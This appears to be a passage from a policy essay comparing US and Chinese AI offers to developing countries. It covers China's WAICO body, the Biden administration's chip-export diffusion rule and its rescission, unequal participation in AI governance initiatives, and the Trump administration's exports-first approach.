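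China's newest offer, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), has given governments a more formal way to show their preferences. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It will have a decision-making council and a secretariat, and its first priority is capacity building.

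Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed the agreement at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), making China the first member to do so. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation was still preparing for full operations.

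Many countries that have now signed China's agreement had sponsored the American resolution in March 2024, including Brazil, Kenya, South Africa, Zambia, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Pakistan. Kenya signed two years after President Ruto's announcement in Washington of the Microsoft data centre. India, Nigeria and Bangladesh also sponsored the resolution but are not among the 37 members that SESEC lists. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, says the country has an invitation and is considering it alongside its other partnerships, and that the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN has no common position.

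Signing on to WAICO is weak evidence that a country has chosen China over the United States. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, called WAICO "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, the Trump administration's partnership on chips and supply chains. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) reports that a data centre campus on the Indonesian island of Batam will run 170,000 Nvidia accelerators from early 2027. An Australian company will operate the campus, and Indonesia will supply the land and power. For poorer neighbours such as Cambodia and Laos, according to the same article, building capacity matters far more than hedging between the powers.

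The membership shows that an intergovernmental body led by China appeals to many of the countries the Biden administration courted. Starr quotes an Indonesian deputy minister who described WAICO as part of "equitable technology transfer", a benefit that both UN resolutions left to mutual agreement. Developing countries can also join as governments, which the Partnership had not allowed. It is too early to know how much influence they will have. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation or simply adopt Chinese standards.

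WAICO also fits poorly with China's earlier position. In July 2024 Fu called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" and wanted it at the centre of AI governance. Two years later China founded a separate body that it hosts, though China says WAICO will support the UN's work.

### Whether Washington had a compelling offer

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, argues that Washington warned developing countries against Chinese technology without making them a compelling offer of its own. The timing supports her criticism, since Chinese companies had been building under the Digital Silk Road for nine years when Blinken launched the Partnership, four months before the administration left office. Warning a government about Huawei does little good if it needs a network now and has no other affordable bid.

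The American offer was always larger than the government's programmes. Countries wanted Nvidia's chips and American cloud services and were willing to pay for them, as the projects in Malaysia and Indonesia show. China's public offer was also modest. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, or 1,000 a year among all of them. Amazon alone had pledged to train 2 million more people by 2025, although its free courses may be much shorter than China's.

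This reply does not address Omaar's point as it applies to the poorest countries, which had the least to offer American companies. DeepSeek's free models reached users in such countries without action by either government.

The United States' greatest advantage was in computing power. The country accounts for roughly 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a UN scientific panel's findings. Advanced chips were therefore the most attractive offer Washington could make, but by late 2024 the administration was preparing new limits on their export.

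## Disputes over chip limits, equal voice and lasting commitment

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips American companies could sell to almost every country. Less than four months earlier, Blinken had promised developing countries wider access to compute, and critics thought the rule withdrew part of that offer.

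### What a middle-tier country could buy

The rule had three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost without restriction: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries. None of them is a developing country. Countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing. These included China, Iran and Russia, but also poorer states such as Myanmar and Syria. Every other country, including India, Kenya, Poland and Switzerland, fell into a middle tier with national caps and licence requirements.

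The caps limited total computing power rather than the number of chips. Analysts usually convert them into H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard. The rule let a single buyer receive 26.9 million units of processing performance each calendar year without a licence, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit was roughly 1,700 chips.

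The annual limit on buying chips without a licence would have been generous for a university in the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by Barath Harithas for the US think tank CSIS, puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the university could have bought about $42 million worth of chips every year without a licence, and few universities anywhere have that much to spend on them.

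A national data centre might have wanted 20,000 chips. It had four ways to get them, with different limits.

| Route | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Did the chips count against the national cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export licence | What remained of the country's 50,000 for 2025 to 2027 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after the government signed an agreement with Washington | What remained of 100,000 | Yes |
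| "National Validated End User" status for the operator | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 | No |
| Renting from an approved cloud company based in the United States or an allied country | Up to 7% of that company's worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | No |

If the data centre had used an ordinary licence, all other large buyers in the country would have had 30,000 chips to share until the end of 2027. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that an operator with validated status would have received its own allowance. But the operator would have had to meet strict security standards, win the approval of four US departments and show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Cutting that dependence would have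 been expensive in countries whose networks run on Huawei equipment.

Most developing countries were far below the cap. Even if Microsoft and G42 had spent their entire $1 billion Kenya investment on chips, they would have bought only about 40,000.

### Whether the caps contradicted the promise

The administration defended the caps by arguing that powerful AI could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such states were already using AI, including American AI, in these ways. China could not lawfully import the best chips, but its companies could rent them in other countries or buy them through shell companies.

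Washington had tried to handle this one deal at a time. From 2023 it required licences for chip exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and it granted some only after months of talks, in which G42 gave up its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from another US think tank, describes the rule as an attempt to replace these negotiations with standard terms. The rule also required companies seeking validated status to promise not to use the chips to violate human rights, whereas the March resolution could only request such restraint.

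The commentary also argues that the rule changed less than it seemed to. Most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States, American companies dominated cloud services, and few countries had the money or ambition to build very large data centres. Harithas's own figures support this. The rule required American companies with approved status to keep half their AI computing power in the United States and three-quarters in the first tier, and he found that the industry as a whole was already distributed that way.

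He nevertheless thought the rule would do lasting damage. He accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia soon, since its chips were one or two generations behind and China needed most of them at home. But he worried that middle-tier countries would gradually pool their resources, design simpler chips of their own and build on China's free models. He also objected to the rule's message, arguing that a country can accept that it will probably not lead in AI but will resent hearing that "you are not allowed to try".

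Harithas also calculated that 50,000 H100s would equal only about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. Each GB300 does more work, so the smaller number would not have meant less computing power. But the cap was fixed through 2027 while American companies kept building, so a country at its limit would have fallen further behind each year.

The developing countries with the most to lose were those planning very large data centres. Harithas expected Malaysia to suffer most, followed by India, with Indonesia and Brazil also badly affected. Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to lease 628 of those megawatts, the kind of arrangement that worried the administration.

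For a university, a hospital or a government department, the rule did not contradict the promise of access. It made small purchases easier in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where every order had previously needed a licence. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) judged 50,000 chips enough for much commercial use in most countries, though not in India. The paper also proposed cutting the licence-free allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300, because smugglers could combine the allowances of several shell organisations.

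For the few developing countries that hoped to compete near the frontier, the chip rule did contradict the March resolution. The resolution had referred to helping countries design and develop AI as well as use it, while the rule limited how far they could go. The rule also did not describe how a country could move into the first tier. Publishing a way to do so would have required little of the administration and answered part of the complaint.

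### What governs chip exports now

The caps never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Harithas had expected the Trump administration to keep and expand the rule. His prediction of drift therefore remains untested. Chinese models are popular in Africa, but more because of their price than because of the caps.

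The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had announced the rescission but had only stopped enforcing the rule. A year after the announcement, the rule was still legally in effect. Officials also drafted a replacement that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

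A new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters again need licences to export to the groups of countries that were subject to this requirement before 2025, which are mostly under arms embargoes or in the Middle East and Central Asia. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips will reach China. Countries outside these groups have no national cap.

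The new rule also restricts remote access to computing power. BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. BIS (2026) said it still wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

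Most developing countries are better off under these terms than under the diffusion rule, at least on paper. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are not clearly better off, because they have exchanged a known cap for licensing decisions they cannot predict. The new requirement also exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so an American cloud company in São Paulo can import chips without the licence that a Brazilian competitor needs. Biden's rule also favoured American cloud companies, but it gave local ones a published allowance.

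### Access and voice

A country can have chips, models and trained staff but no part in deciding how the world governs AI. Developing countries, for example, had no say in the diffusion rule, though it set the terms on which most of them could buy the technology. The White House mentioned ten months of engagement with Congress, industry and foreign "allies and partners", but no general consultation of the countries in the middle tier.

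The most cited evidence on equal voice comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a United Nations advisory body. The administration had called that body's proposals for a panel and a fund premature. The report examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits.

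Seven countries took part in all seven initiatives, and 118 took part in none. The 118 were spread unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

| Regional group | Countries in none of the seven initiatives |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The seven countries are the members of the G7. Since one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, no other country could have taken part in all of them, which makes the first finding less striking. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends on what the advisory body chose to count. The body left out the two 2024 General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, in which developing countries took part. It also did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged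 to the African Union or the European Union.

The best reply came from Kerry (2024), whose *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly* responded to a leaked draft of the report. He argued that the G7 countries naturally took the lead because AI was most advanced there and they most urgently needed to act. Small groups of like-minded countries can also agree faster than 193 governments with very different interests. He added that the count overlooked indirect participation, and named 19 Global South countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, that had joined at least one of several such efforts.

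Kerry's reply explains why the G7 moved first, but not why so many countries were still absent years later. Only three of the 19 countries he named are in sub-Saharan Africa, which fits the UN's figures. The United States took part in all seven initiatives, five of which date from Biden's term, so the administration helped build the arrangements that left many countries out.

The Biden administration could fairly say that it had tried to include more countries in AI governance. It heard from 120 countries on its March 2024 UN resolution on AI, which the 193 members of the General Assembly adopted without a vote. Kenya was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. In September 2024, despite its earlier objections, the administration joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, in which UN members agreed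 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it.

These steps gave developing countries some influence, mostly over nonbinding texts. Consultation also leaves the drafter to decide which suggestions to accept. No developing-country government had a seat in the Partnership, where members were promising money and services.

Critics connect voice with technological sovereignty, which Okolo defines as the ability to make independent choices about AI, with less reliance on foreign companies. She does not expect countries in Africa, the Caribbean or the South Pacific to make their own chips soon, and she wants American companies to keep supplying them. But she wants that support to help these countries develop their own auditors, regulators and researchers, who would work under rules their own countries have written. She argues that rules wealthy countries write alone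 will lack legitimacy elsewhere and fit badly with other legal systems and institutions.

Some of the administration's offers met this test. The March resolution called for help with national regulation. Training officials can also make taking part in negotiations more useful, because a government without AI specialists will struggle to influence a negotiation about testing AI models, even if it has a vote. According to Kerry, many UN members also cared more about gaining AI's benefits than about the safety and ethics questions that preoccupy specialists.

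Access can help a country gain a voice, but it does not replace one. The supplier can change the terms, as Malaysia and Brazil learned in November 2026. A country that has no part in writing those terms can only accept them or look for another supplier.

### What survived the change of president

Like every American administration, Biden's could not bind its successor. Its defenders can add that in its last year it used the means it had: a UN text that would outlast it, companies with their own reasons to continue, and requests to Congress for money. Critics reply that a government with so little time left should not have launched a programme that depended on its successor.

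Okolo argues more broadly that developing countries need partnerships that last for decades, with funding that survives elections. She compares the $15 million and $33 million that the US government announced for AI capacity building with the European Union's Africa Initiative, which has allocated €500.5 million to joint research in many fields. After January 2025, the US effort lost staff as well as funding. In July 2025 the State Department dismissed diplomats and experts from its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which in effect split up the office that ran much of this work.

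The Trump administration's policy is based on exports. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, stated that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". An executive order the same month created the American AI Exports Program. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the programme supports "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data systems, models and cybersecurity with applications for fields such as health care, education and agriculture.

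Supporters of this approach believe that countries adopt standards by using technology. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American rules for using and developing AI will spread with American products. It also argues that exports create jobs at home and that strict security rules keep the technology from adversaries. On this view, a hospital that runs on American systems spreads American standards more effectively than a resolution its government may ignore. A complete package also suits a buyer with few engineers, and a sale that pays for itself doesn't depend on an aid budget that a later president could freeze.

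This is a serious answer to the complaint that Washington had warned against Chinese technology without offering an alternative. It works less well for countries that cannot pay. In November 2025 the State Department offered up to $150 million to expand medical deliveries in Africa by Zipline, an American drone company, if African governments signed contracts worth $400 million. Okolo doubts that heavily indebted governments can afford this. Kenya's failure to guarantee payments for Microsoft's data centre suggests her doubts are justified.

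The Biden and Trump administrations have more in common than their language suggests. Biden's White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and the Trump administration kept the rivalry with China, the reliance on American companies and the use of chip exports as leverage. The investment in Cassava also survived, as did a separate $300 million US government investment in its data centre business. These commitments probably lasted because investments in a company are harder to abandon than a plan to spend aid.

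The Trump administration dropped most of the inclusive parts of Biden's programme. Support for human rights, local policy frameworks and research partnerships lost its funding or its staff. The State Department's 2026 grant, "Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption", still pays to prepare countries to use AI, but now so that they will buy American products. Okolo also sees a difficulty in asking countries to adopt American governance models, because the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law for them to copy.

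US policy changed more sharply at the UN. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Biden's diplomats had also resisted new UN bodies, but they had negotiated over the plans and accepted a compromise.

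An exports-first policy is not necessarily more reliable for the buyer. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington published one set of worldwide chip rules, stopped enforcing it, drafted and withdrew another, and then imposed licence requirements on five more countries. Indonesia's planned data centre campus on Batam, which has a non-American operator, may now need a licence that was not required when its backers announced the project.
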